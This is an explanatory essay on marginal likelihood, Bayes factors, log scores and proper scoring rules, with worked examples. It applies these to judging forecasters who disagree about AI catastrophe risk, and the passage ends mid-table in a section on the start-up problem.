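# Marginal likelihood as a running log score, and its use in judging rival camps on AI risk

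## Probability forecasts, Bayes factors and the two camps

The marginal likelihood of a statistical model is the probability the model gave to the data before anyone saw them. Statisticians use it to compare rival models. A model that gave more probability to what happened gains credibility relative to its rival. The same comparison works for people if they state their expectations as probabilities. It might help in the dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe.

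Informed people disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of people who were worried about AI and a group who were much less worried for the probability that this happens by 2100. The institute defined existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse in population or world output that lasts at least a million years. The median worried participant ended at 20%, about 167 times the median skeptic's 0.12%.

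Governments and companies are making decisions about AI now, before anyone can know whether it will cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would leave few people or none to check who had been right. It would therefore help to compare the two camps on smaller questions that will be settled within months or a few years, such as whether a company will release a certain system by a certain date, or whether testers will find a certain dangerous ability in one. If the outlook behind a high or low estimate of catastrophe also shapes what people expect on these questions, the two camps will give different probabilities, and the outcomes will be evidence for one camp over the other.

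### What a camp is

"Camp" here means a group treated as a single forecaster because its members share a view of how likely AI is to cause catastrophe. This is a fairly rough simplification. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports the range of final estimates around each camp's median, which was 0.0001% to 2% among the skeptics and 2.4% to 55% among the concerned. The highest skeptic estimate was only 0.4 percentage points below the lowest concerned one, while estimates among the skeptics differed by as much as a factor of 20,000.

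The labels also suggest a difference in attitude that often doesn't exist. Many of the "skeptics" describe themselves as concerned about advanced AI, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The Forecasting Research Institute adds that people within each group disagree about which dangers are likely. Someone who expects very fast progress and little danger, or slow progress that ends badly, will side with one camp on some small questions and with the other camp on the rest. Speaking of "camp A's forecast" therefore requires a rule for combining many people's forecasts into one number, such as taking the median.

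### One question, two forecasts

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1, or the equivalent percentage, that a forecaster gives to a possible outcome before anyone knows whether it will occur. Suppose that on a single yes/no question, camp A gives the event 70%, camp B gives it 50%, and the event happens.

Camp A had assigned a probability of 0.7 to what occurred, and camp B had assigned 0.5. Statisticians call these numbers likelihoods when they hold the data fixed and compare how probable each hypothesis made them. The Bayes factor for camp A against camp B is the ratio of the two likelihoods, 0.7/0.5 = 1.4.

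A Bayes factor changes odds. The odds between two hypotheses are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other; the prior odds are what a person held before seeing the data, and the posterior odds are what the person should hold afterwards. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, state the rule in a line:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{Bayes factor} \times \text{prior odds}$$

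A reader who began with even odds between the camps now has odds of 1.4 to 1, a probability of about 58% for camp A. A reader who began at 10 to 1 against camp A is still at about 7 to 1 against it. Both multiplied their prior odds by the same Bayes factor, 1.4, and they still disagree. The Bayes factor equals the final odds only for someone who started from even odds. *The Single Most Prevalent Misinterpretation of Bayes' Rule* (Bayesian Spectacles) ranks confusing the two as the most common error of all.

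A Bayes factor of 1.4 is very weak evidence. Kass and Raftery reproduce a scale from Harold Jeffreys on which a factor between 1 and 3.2 deserves no more than a bare mention, one between 10 and 100 is strong evidence, and one over 100 is decisive. They warn that the grades are rough and depend on the setting; a criminal court might want a factor of 1,000. But Bayes factors multiply. If camp A kept saying 70% and camp B 50%, each time knowing all the earlier answers, and the event happened on fourteen questions in a row, the combined factor would be 1.4 to the fourteenth power, or about 111. Small questions are therefore useful because a few dozen together might matter, even though each one matters little.

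If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the main question will provide little evidence between the two forecasts. The median skeptic gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the median worried participant gave it 80%, so the Bayes factor in favour of the skeptic would be only 1.25. After a 77-year wait, this would be weaker evidence than the single hypothetical question above would provide. If a catastrophe did happen, the factor would be 167 in favour of the worried participant, which is decisive on Jeffreys's scale but would come too late to be useful.

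### Averaging over what a model leaves open

So far each camp has given a single probability. A statistical model seldom provides one so directly, because its prediction depends on unknown quantities called parameters. Camp A's 70% could have come from a model with one parameter, the rate at which events of this sort happen. Its members might think this rate is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, in which case the probability they should announce is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

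The two weights of one half form a prior, though in a slightly different sense from the one above. Prior odds compare one model with another; this prior spreads belief over the possible values of an unknown quantity inside a single model. The probability that a model gives to the observed data, averaged over this prior, is its marginal likelihood, which many statisticians simply call its evidence. For a parameter θ that can take any value in a range, the average becomes an integral:

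$$p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid \theta, M)\,\pi(\theta \mid M)\,d\theta$$

Here D stands for the data, M for the model and π for the prior. The Bayes factor between two models is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods.

Averaging over θ, rather than scoring each model at its best-fitting value, penalizes a model for spreading probability over counts that did not occur. *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence* (Morey, Romeijn and Rouder, 2015) gives a hypothetical example in which an assistant watches security footage from a breakfast restaurant and finds 50 slices of buttered toast falling to the floor, 30 of them butter-side down. A model on which the butter makes no difference, so that θ is exactly one half, gave this count a probability of 0.042. A looser model, which allows θ to be anything between 0 and 1 and puts most of its weight near the middle,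 gave it 0.037. The looser model includes the value 0.6, which fits the data perfectly and on its own would have given the count a probability of about 0.115. But the looser model did not single out 0.6 in advance, and its average also includes values of θ that made the observed count much less likely.

A model that commits to a direction can do better or much worse. The hypothesis that toast tends to land butter-side down keeps only the values above one half from the same prior. This raises the probability of 30 to 0.066, which beats the no-difference model by a factor of about 1.6. The opposite hypothesis, which keeps only the values below one half, gives 30 a probability of 0.007.

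The Bayes factor therefore depends on a prior that somebody had to choose. Kass and Raftery note that a prior can bring in outside knowledge but is hard to set when there isn't any. Human forecasters still face this difficulty, but they deal with it in their heads. A camp has no written parameters or prior, and the 70% its members report is already an average over the possibilities they weighed. That figure is enough to compare camps, because the Bayes factor uses only the probability each side gave to what happened.

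### Logarithms, nats and bits

The probability of a long run of outcomes is tiny, and products are awkward to follow, so people who compare forecasts usually take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a yes/no question, the score is at most zero, and it is zero only if the forecaster was certain of the right answer. Scores closer to zero are better.

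The unit of a log score depends on the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms give nats, and base-2 logarithms give bits. Bits are easier to picture, because a lead of one bit is a factor of two in probability. One nat is a factor of about 2.72, or about 1.44 bits.

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Camp A's probability for that outcome | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Camp B's probability for that outcome | 0.50 | 0.50 |
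| Bayes factor, A against B | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Camp A's log score | −0.357 nats (−0.515 bits) | −1.204 nats (−1.737 bits) |
| Camp B's log score | −0.693 nats (−1 bit) | −0.693 nats (−1 bit) |
| A's score minus B's | +0.336 nats (+0.485 bits) | −0.511 nats (−0.737 bits) |

Camp B's forecast of 50% loses exactly one bit whether or not the event occurs. Camp A scores better than Camp B if the event occurs and worse if it doesn't. Camp A could lose more relative to Camp B than it could gain, which is reasonable because it claims the event is more likely than not.

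The last row is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. The statistician I. J. Good called this logarithm the "weight of evidence". A difference in log scores therefore gives the same information as a Bayes factor. This holds for any amount of data because, as *Efficient Approximations for the Marginal Likelihood of Incomplete Data* (2013) notes, the model with the highest log marginal likelihood also has the best total log score when it forecasts the data one item at a time.

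### Accuracy, evidence and truth

A person's accuracy, the evidence for a model, and the truth of a claim about catastrophe are different things, though they are easy to confuse.

A forecaster's accuracy depends on both the person and the questions. Someone may forecast elections well because of habits like looking up how often similar things have happened and revising promptly, which have nothing to do with any opinion about AI. The record also covers only the questions the person was asked, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most research on human forecasting concerns geopolitical events no more than two years ahead. Records on different questions are hard to compare because one set may have been easier.

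A Bayes factor measures evidence by comparing models on the same data. Rouder and Morey (2019), in *Teaching Bayes' Theorem*, define the strength of evidence as relative predictive accuracy, and Kass and Raftery stress that a Bayes factor can be read this way without supposing that either model is true. The best model in the comparison may still be a poor one. Morey and colleagues give the example of the string 010101010101. Suppose that in every model each digit is an independent draw with some fixed chance of being a 1. A chance of one half then predicts the string best, and beats a chance of 0.7, for instance, by a factor of about 2.8. But the digits alternate, and none of these models can represent that. A forecaster who expected the alternation and gave 90% to the correct digit each time would beat the best of them by a factor of more than 1,000. Similarly, camp A could predict better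 than camp B for years while both missed what was driving events.

A Bayes factor of 100 between the camps is very different from a Bayes factor of 100 between catastrophe and no catastrophe, because each camp gives catastrophe a probability rather than a yes or no. Suppose camp A is the concerned camp, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and camp B is the skeptical camp, which puts it at 0.12%. A reader who trusts them equally and averages their estimates gets about 10.1%. If camp A then wins the single question, the reader's odds move to 1.4 to 1 in its favor, and the weighted average rises to about 11.7%. Even if camp A keeps winning until the reader trusts it completely, the estimate rises only to 20%, which still makes catastrophe unlikely.

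Even the small update from 10.1% to 11.7% depends on the assumption that trust earned on questions about next year's AI carries over fully to a question about 2100. Bayes' rule requires the update if each camp's short-range and long-range forecasts come from one connected model of the world, but not if they come from separate habits of thought. The Forecasting Research Institute expects most of its short-range questions to have answers in 2030, and considers it an open question how much those answers should change anyone's estimate for 2100.

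## Why the marginal likelihood is a sum of log scores

If a model forecasts data one item at a time, and each forecast takes account of all the earlier items, the log scores of the forecasts add up to the logarithm of the model's marginal likelihood for the whole data set. This follows from the definition of conditional probability. A Bayes factor between two models therefore also compares their forecasting records, and people can have a forecasting record without having a model.

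### The chain rule

Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the outcomes in the order in which they arrive. The probability of the first two together is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first:

$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)$$

This only rearranges the definition of conditional probability. A third outcome brings in one more factor, p(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and the pattern continues for as long as there are data. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gets the general rule by writing each factor as a ratio:

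$$p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) = \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_i)}{p(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}$$

Multiply these ratios together, from the first outcome to the last, and each numerator cancels the next denominator. Only the probability of the whole sequence remains. Logarithms then turn the product into a sum:

$$\log p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

For the first outcome there is nothing to condition on, and the term is simply log p(x₁). Each term on the right is the log score of a one-step-ahead forecast, meaning a probability for the next outcome from a forecaster who knows all the earlier ones. (Many statisticians reverse the sign and speak of log loss, in which case smaller is better.)

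The derivation requires all the probabilities to come from one joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of outcomes. The outcomes don't have to be independent of each other, and the model doesn't have to be true.

### Learning between forecasts

The marginal likelihood of a model with an unknown parameter θ is an average over θ, so the model's forecasts must average over θ as well. But the weights in that average change from one forecast to the next. After i outcomes, Bayes' rule turns the prior π into a posterior, which puts more weight on the values of θ that made those outcomes probable:

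$$\pi_i(\theta) = \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_i \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{\int p(x_1,\dots,x_i \mid \theta')\,\pi(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The forecast for the next outcome averages over this posterior. Statisticians call it the posterior predictive probability:

$$p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_i) = \int p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_i,\theta)\,\pi_i(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Substituting the first formula into the second shows that the forecast is the marginal likelihood of the first i + 1 outcomes divided by that of the first i. These ratios are the factors in the chain rule, so their product is the marginal likelihood of all the data. In *Models and Selection Criteria for Regression and Classification*, Heckerman and Meek (1997) describe each term in the sum as the model's prediction for the next case after averaging over its parameters.

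No outcome contributes to its own forecast, so a model can't raise its total by fitting the data after the fact. The same is true of cross-validation, a common method in which a statistician predicts each item from all the others. But in cross-validation, any two items help to predict each other. The tutorial abstract *Prequential Analysis* treats this as a remaining, indirect source of bias, which forecasting in sequence avoids.

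### Four tosses of a coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias θ, the chance that a toss gives a 1, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely under the prior. After i tosses, k of them ones, the posterior predictive probability that the next toss gives a 1 is (k + 1)/(i + 2), a rule Laplace recommended. As Grünwald points out, this is the observed frequency of ones after adding one imaginary 1 and one imaginary 0 to the data.

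The table follows this learning model through the tosses 1, 1, 0, 1, alongside a forecaster who assigns a 70% probability to a 1 on every toss.

| Toss | Outcome | Learning model's probability of a 1 | Its probability for the outcome | Its log score (bits) | Fixed forecaster's probability for the outcome | Bayes factor so far, fixed against learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1.000 | 0.7 | 1.40 |
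| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −0.585 | 0.7 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | −2.000 | 0.3 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1 | 3/5 | 3/5 | −0.737 | 0.7 | 2.06 |
| All four | | | 1/20 | −4.322 | 0.1029 | 2.06 |

The learning model's four probabilities multiply to 1/20. The integral over the prior gives the same number without any forecasting:

$$\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{5} = \frac{1}{20}$$

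Each forecast must use the earlier tosses. *Better together?* (2017) contrasts this sum with one that scores every outcome from the prior alone. Here, the prior alone would give each outcome a probability of 1/2, and those probabilities multiply to 1/16, which is not the marginal likelihood.

It also matters that the model averages over θ instead of adopting the best estimate so far. After two ones in two tosses, the best-fitting θ is 100%. A forecaster who announced 100% and then saw a 0 would get a log score of minus infinity, and no later success could raise the total.

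The best single value in hindsight is θ = 3/4, which would have given these four tosses a probability of about 0.105, roughly twice the learning model's 1/20. The learning model's probability is lower because θ was unknown at the start, and the looser model of falling toast lost probability for the same kind of reason. The prior affects the first few terms most, and *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026) describes a variant of the score that leaves them out.

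The fixed forecaster wins by a factor of about 2.06, or just over one bit. It never learns, but its 70% happens to be close to the observed frequency of three ones in four tosses. It even gains on the third toss, which was a 0, because it gave a 1 a probability of 70%, while two ones in a row had taken the learning model up to 75%. A longer run from a fair coin would reverse the result. If 40 tosses produced 20 ones, the learning model would lead by a factor of about 6.4.

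### Does the order matter?

Suppose the tosses had come out 0, 1, 1, 1. The learning model would have given these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5. Their product is again 1/20, although the outcomes came in a different order. The Bayes factor in favor of the fixed forecaster would have been 0.6 after the first toss, an outcome it gave only a 30% chance, and would still have finished at 2.06. Anyone who stopped after one toss would have favored the learning model with this order and the fixed forecaster with the original one.

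The totals agree because the learning model is exchangeable, which means the probability it gives to a sequence depends on how many ones there are and not on where they fall. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (2019) proves that, for exchangeable data, the log score is the only score of this sequential kind that guarantees a coherent evaluation of models, and notes that the alternatives can depend on the order. Squared error, for example, adds up the squared differences between each outcome, coded as 1 or 0, and the forecast probability of a 1. The learning model's total is about 1.084 for the order 1, 1, 0, 1 and about 1.104 for 0, 1, 1, 1.

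Questions about AI aren't exchangeable in this sense. Whether a company releases a system by June and whether testers find a dangerous ability in it are different events, and swapping their answers would describe a different outcome. But the chain rule still guarantees something weaker. If every question keeps its answer and only the order in which the answers arrive changes, a forecaster with a joint distribution ends with the same total log score, because the joint probability of those answers doesn't depend on their order.

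This guarantee holds for people only to the extent that their forecasts are consistent. A camp might revise its views sharply after a surprising product release and hardly at all after a surprising test result, in ways that no joint distribution would allow. Its total score could then depend on which answer came first.

### What Dawid added

The chain rule is elementary probability, and the log score is older than the prequential approach. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, credit the log score to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good.

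The statistician A. P. Dawid made sequential forecasts the basis for judging statistical methods in general. Dawid presented this "prequential approach" in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (*Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, 1984). Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, later summarized the idea as converting any method of inference into a forecasting system, then seeing how well its one-step-ahead forecasts did.

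Dawid reversed the usual order of explanation by starting from the forecasts. A Bayesian textbook can start from the marginal likelihood and then mention that it breaks up into forecasts. *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* observes that the marginal likelihood is a special case of Dawid's approach, and that the approach also works with loss functions other than the logarithmic one.

The approach comes with a restriction that Dawid and Vovk named the weak prequential principle in 1999. In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, Dawid says that the assessment of a forecasting system "should depend only on the forecasts it in fact delivered" for the outcomes that occurred. What the system would have forecast for another sequence of outcomes is irrelevant, and so is the theory behind its forecasts, however true or elegant.

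If the theory is irrelevant, a forecaster doesn't need one. Dawid's 1984 list of forecasting systems begins with "no system", and his example is a series of day-by-day weather forecasts. The list also includes a full probability model, a statistical model with unknown parameters, and a rule that always uses whichever model has done best so far. Dawid had made a similar point in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), where he observed that a forecaster can arrive at probabilities without any explicit modeling.

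### The same sum as a code length

Jorma Rissanen reached much the same sum while working on data compression. Under his minimum description length principle, learning is a search for regularities that shorten the description of the data. An outcome to which a forecaster gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, so the code length for a whole sequence is the total log loss in bits. For the tosses 1, 1, 0, 1, this is 4.32 bits with the learning model's forecasts and 3.28 bits with the fixed 70%. Writing the four digits without a model takes 4 bits, so the learning model doesn't compress such a short string.

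In the predictive version of the principle, a statistician re-estimates the parameters after each outcome, forecasts the next one as if the estimates were correct, and adds up the losses. Grünwald also calls this the prequential form, in Dawid's honor. He reports that Rissanen and Dawid independently discovered the result behind it in 1984. For well-behaved models with k parameters, the total loss over n outcomes exceeds that of the best fit in hindsight by about (k/2) log n, plus an amount that stays bounded as n grows.

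The loss from averaging over a prior grows at the same rate. After four tosses, the learning model was about 1.1 bits behind the best hindsight value. After 100 tosses with 75 ones, it would be about 3.2 bits behind, so 25 times as much data adds only about two bits to the gap. Over a long record, an uninformative prior therefore matters much less than a persistent difference in forecast quality.

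Compression requires the sender and receiver to share a forecasting rule that covers every history that might arise, because the receiver has to reconstruct each forecast from the outcomes decoded so far. Dawid's approach only scores the forecasts that somebody issued, so it doesn't need such a rule.

### A likelihood without a model

We can give a likelihood to a forecaster who never wrote down a model by multiplying the probabilities the forecaster gave to what happened. A likelihood normally comes from a joint distribution, which this forecaster hasn't supplied, but many joint distributions would have produced exactly the forecasts on record. By the chain rule, they all give the observed data the same probability, which is that product, so we don't need to know which of them, if any, describes the forecaster.

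A complete strategy for four yes/no outcomes needs 15 forecasts: one for the first outcome, two for the second (one for each possible first outcome), four for the third and eight for the fourth. The record contains only four of them. For 20 questions, a complete strategy has 1,048,575 forecasts, of which the record contains 20. The missing forecasts could take any values without changing the likelihood. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) shows that a score based on betting also stays the same when every forecast for a situation that never arose is replaced.

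The ratio of two such likelihoods also has a betting interpretation that doesn't require either forecaster to have a model. Dawid and Vovk imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against a forecaster at odds the forecaster considers fair. If the gambler gave probability q to what happened and the forecaster gave it p, the bet multiplies the gambler's money by q/p. A gambler who used the fixed 70% to bet against the learning model would have had £1.40 after the first toss and about £2.06 after the fourth (see the last column of the table). The forecaster expects the gambler to break even on every bet, so a fortune that grew without limit would discredit the forecaster. When both have joint distributions, the gambler's money equals the likelihood ratio. Dawid and Vovk think the argument is still intuitively compelling when they don't.

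A likelihood ratio shows only which forecaster did better, but the issued forecasts can also help to judge whether either did well. Dawid's slides give a test that compares the outcomes with the forecasts directly, for yes/no outcomes coded as 1 and 0:

$$Z = \frac{\sum (x_i - p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

If the forecasts are right, Z behaves over a long series like a draw from the standard normal distribution, almost regardless of the joint distribution behind them. In the earlier case, camp A said 70% fourteen times, camp B said 50%, and the event happened every time, so the Bayes factor favored camp A by about 111. But camp A's Z is about 2.4, and a value that far from zero would turn up in only about one in 70 series if the 70% forecasts were right. Camp A was therefore probably too cautious, even though it clearly beat camp B. The one-in-70 figure is rough because fourteen questions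 is a short series. Camp B's Z is about 3.7, even further from zero.

Some quantities cannot be calculated without the missing forecasts. Suppose a second forecaster issued the same forecasts as the learning model on all four tosses, but would have given a 1 a probability of 2/3 on the second toss even if the first had come out 0. The learning model would have given it 1/3. The two have identical records and likelihoods. But before the first toss, the probability of a 1 on the second toss was 1/2 for the learning model and 2/3 for the second forecaster. Dawid and Vovk give such marginal probabilities as their first example of what cannot be recovered from the issued forecasts and the outcomes.

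For the camps in the AI dispute, the missing forecasts include all those they would have made if an earlier question had gone the other way. If that surprise never happened, a camp that would have changed its mind can have the same score as one that would have explained the surprise away.

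## What the log score rewards and punishes

The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is another way to total a forecasting record. It adds up squared errors instead of log scores. The two totals can rank the same forecasters differently, and only the log score gives a Bayes factor.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and announces a probability q. The expected log score is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.7. The expected squared error is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest at the same value. The absolute distance between forecast and outcome isn't proper. Its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4q, so the forecaster would do best to announce 100%.

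There are many proper scoring rules. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that almost any decision problem produces one. Someone takes the forecast at face value and chooses the action that looks best, and the forecaster's score is the resulting loss. Suppose a regulator can order a safety test that costs 1 unit, and would lose 10 units by skipping the test on a system that turned out to be dangerous. The regulator orders the test whenever the forecast of danger is above 10%. A forecaster has no reason to lie under this rule, but forecasts of 15% and 90% would always get the same score.

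### Why the log score gives the Bayes factor

Bayes factors multiply across questions, so a score that adds across questions can match them only if it turns multiplication into addition. The logarithm is the only continuous function that does this, apart from a constant factor that sets the unit.

Suppose a camp gives one event a probability of 80% and, after it happens, gives a second event 50%, and that happens too. Together, the forecasts give the pair a probability of 40%, and their log scores add up to ln 0.4, the same score as for a single question on whether both events would happen. Under the Brier score, the squared errors of the two forecasts add up to 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, but the squared error for the single question is 0.36. Whoever writes the questions can therefore change a camp's total Brier score by merging or splitting them.

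In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes base their uniqueness result on coherence. They call a scoring method coherent if the scores for observations taken one at a time add up to the score for all of them together, whatever the prior and the number of observations. The total then doesn't depend on how the data are ordered or grouped, which is a natural requirement when the data are exchangeable.

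The theorem also covers learning rules other than ordinary Bayesian updating. A loss l measures how badly a parameter value fits an observation, and each observation multiplies that value's weight by exp(−wl), where w sets the speed of learning. The score for the next observation is the logarithm of the average of g(l), where g is a continuous function that falls as the loss rises. Fong and Holmes prove that coherence requires g(l) to be exp(−wl). If the parameter has only one possible value, coherence requires g(l₁)g(l₂) = g(l₁ + l₂), which only exponential functions satisfy. Allowing a second value then requires the score to use the same w as the learning rule. In ordinary Bayesian learning, w is 1 and the loss is minus the log probability of the observation, so the total score is the log marginal likelihood.

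The result holds whether or not the model is true. But it assumes that the data are exchangeable, which questions about AI are not, and it covers only scores that are logarithms of an average. The argument about merging and splitting questions is probably more useful for judging camps because it needs only the chain rule.

The log score is also local: it depends only on the probability given to what happened. Suppose three companies are racing to release a system. One camp gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, another gives them 50%, 49% and 1%, and the first company wins. Both camps get the same log score, but the squared errors over all three companies add up to 0.38 for the first camp and 0.49 for the second. Dawid and Musio note that locality essentially singles out the log score. This doesn't hold for yes/no questions, where every rule is local because the probability of one answer fixes the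 probability of the other.

### The case for other rules

Dawid and Musio argue that statisticians should sometimes replace the log score when they compare models. Another proper scoring rule usually makes less efficient use of the same data, but it may be easier to compute, less sensitive to a few strange observations, or better suited to a particular decision, as in the regulator's test.

Their main concern is improper priors, which give the possible values of a parameter an infinite total weight. A statistician who wants to express ignorance might give equal weight to every real number. Bayes' rule often turns such a prior into a sensible posterior, but the marginal likelihood still depends on an arbitrary constant. Multiplying all the weights by 1,000 would express the same ignorance but make the marginal likelihood 1,000 times as large.

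The Hyvärinen score avoids the problem by using only the slope and curvature of the logarithm of the predictive density, which the constant doesn't affect. *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score* (Shao, Jacob and colleagues, 2017) proves under strong assumptions that the score eventually selects the right model when neither candidate is a special case of the other. The score requires continuous data. For counts, *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (Dawid, Musio and Columbu, 2017) uses a rule based on the ratios between the probabilities of neighboring counts. In that paper's simulations, the scores tended to favor the correct model as observations accumulated, but they could still favor the wrong one after 1,000 observations.

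Camps don't have this problem, because a camp's probabilities for yes and no add up to 100%, so they can't include an arbitrary constant. The arguments from robustness and from particular decisions do apply to camps, but accepting them means giving up the Bayes factor.

Grazian, Masiani and Robert (2015), in *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"*, object that a difference in a score other than the log score is hard to read as a strength of evidence. Dawid and Musio (2015), in *Rejoinder to "Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules"*, reply that anyone who takes a particular decision problem seriously should use the rule that belongs to it, and then the score is simply the loss. But they doubt that another rule could supply a "pseudo-Bayes factor". Multiplying a score by a positive constant doesn't change which model wins, so the size of the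 lead has no fixed meaning as evidence. That might not matter to a regulator with one decision to make, but a reader who wants to know how far to shift trust from one camp to another needs the log score.

### A reversal over ten questions

Suppose two camps forecast ten events. Camp A gives each event a 99% probability, camp B gives each 80%, and nine of the ten happen.

| | Camp A (99%) | Camp B (80%) |
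|---|---|---|
| Log score for each event that happened (nats) | −0.010 | −0.223 |
| Log score for the event that didn't | −4.605 | −1.609 |
| **Total log score** | **−4.70** | **−3.62** |
| Squared error for each event that happened | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Squared error for the event that didn't | 0.9801 | 0.64 |
| **Total squared error (Brier score)** | **0.981** | **1.000** |

Camp B has the better log score by 1.08 nats, a Bayes factor of about 2.9, but Camp A has the lower, and therefore better, Brier score.

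The events happened 90% of the time, so camp A was off by 9 percentage points and camp B by 10. The Brier score depends on the square of this gap, so it narrowly favors camp A. The log score depends on the ratio of the forecast probability to the actual frequency, and it favors camp B. Camp A gave a 1% chance to failures that occurred 10% of the time, which is too low by a factor of ten, while camp B's 20% was too high by a factor of two.

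If the failure came last, camp A would be ahead by a factor of 6.8 after nine questions, and the failure would then multiply the odds by 20 in favor of camp B. Camp A needs 15 successes to make up for one failure, because each success multiplies the odds in its favor by only about 1.24.

A forecaster can therefore be right more often than a rival and still have a worse log score. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern among neural networks that classify images. The largest convolutional networks tested were relatively accurate, but their predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated and their log scores on new images were bad.

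The better rule depends on whether the difference between 1% and 10% matters more than the difference between 50% and 59%. The Brier score treats the two alike, while the log score gives more weight to the first. In a dispute over catastrophe, it matters a great deal whether a danger is ten times as likely as someone thought, so the log score seems the better fit. But under the log score, one surprise can outweigh a long run of good forecasts.

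### Forecasts of zero

A forecast of 0% for something that happens gets a log score of minus infinity. Likewise, under Bayes' rule, a model that gave the data zero probability has a marginal likelihood of zero, so its posterior probability is zero whatever its prior odds. The Brier score, by contrast, caps the penalty for a wrong forecast. If camp A had said 100% on all ten questions, its squared errors would have added up to 1.000, tying it with camp B.

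An infinite penalty is fair to a mathematical model, because the model ruled out something that happened, but less fair to a person who types 0% and means "less than half a percent". There are a few common remedies.

The simplest is to set limits, for instance by counting every forecast below 1% as 1% and every forecast above 99% as 99%. The worst possible score on a question is then −4.6 nats, or −6.9 with a floor of 0.1%. The score remains proper, but a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.01% chance no longer gains anything by saying so instead of 1%. This matters when forecasters disagree about small probabilities, since a 1% floor would raise the median skeptic's 0.12% for catastrophe more than eightfold.

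Another remedy is to mix each forecast with a small share of a 50% forecast, for instance by replacing p with 0.98p + 0.01. A forecast of 0% becomes 1%, 50% stays at 50%, and the change never lowers the score on a question by more than about 0.02 nats. If the organizers do the blending, though, forecasters can gain by exaggerating. Someone who believes 90% should announce about 90.8%, which blends to 90%. It is better for a camp to blend its own forecast before submitting it.

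A camp's score also depends on how it combines its members' forecasts. The average of their probabilities is zero only if every member says zero, but the median is zero if most of them do.

The organizers need to choose a remedy before anyone knows the answers, because the choice can decide the winner. In the ten-question example, capping all forecasts at 95% would raise camp A's total to −3.46 nats, enough to beat camp B.

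### When neither forecaster is right

If all the forecasters are wrong, the winner over a long record is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If outcomes really follow the distribution Q and a forecaster uses P, the divergence is

$$K(Q,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

This is the average log score that the forecaster loses per observation by using P instead of Q. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

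Suppose the events in the example are independent and each really has a 90% chance. Camp A's 99% forecast has a divergence of 0.144 nats, and camp B's 80% forecast has a divergence of 0.037. Camp B therefore gains an average of 0.108 nats per question over camp A, which gives a Bayes factor of about 48,000 after 100 questions. A reader who considered only these two camps would be almost certain of camp B, even though each of its forecasts is 10 points too low. A third forecaster who said 90% would be expected to beat camp B by a factor of about 39 on the same questions.

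Dawid and Musio give the general rule for independent data. The better forecaster's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the chance variation around it grows only with the square root of that number. That forecaster can therefore trail for quite a while. In the example, camp A would still lead after 100 questions about 12% of the time.

The divergence is also an average over the questions somebody chose to ask. A camp might understand companies' release schedules very well but have little idea what safety testers will find. Adding questions about releases would make that camp look closer to the truth without any change in what it knows.

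In their rejoinder, Dawid and Musio say it seems natural to choose the model that has predicted best so far, since this suggests it might continue to do so. They caution that past success is not an infallible guide to the future.

### The start-up problem

A model's first few forecasts depend mostly on its prior, yet they count as much toward the marginal likelihood as later ones. Dawid called this the start-up problem in 1992. Fong and Holmes calculate that 10% of the terms in the marginal likelihood come from forecasts that used, on average, less than 5% of the data.

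Fong and Holmes show how much damage it can do in a regression with 100 simulated observations. The true relationship was a straight line with a slope of 0.5, plus random noise. They compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic curve, and tried three priors for the coefficients of x and x², all centered on zero, with variances of 0.1, 1 and 10,000. The table gives log marginal likelihoods in nats. The last row leaves out an initial 10% of the data and rescales the result to 100 observations.

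| Prior variance | Constant | Straight line (true) | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 |
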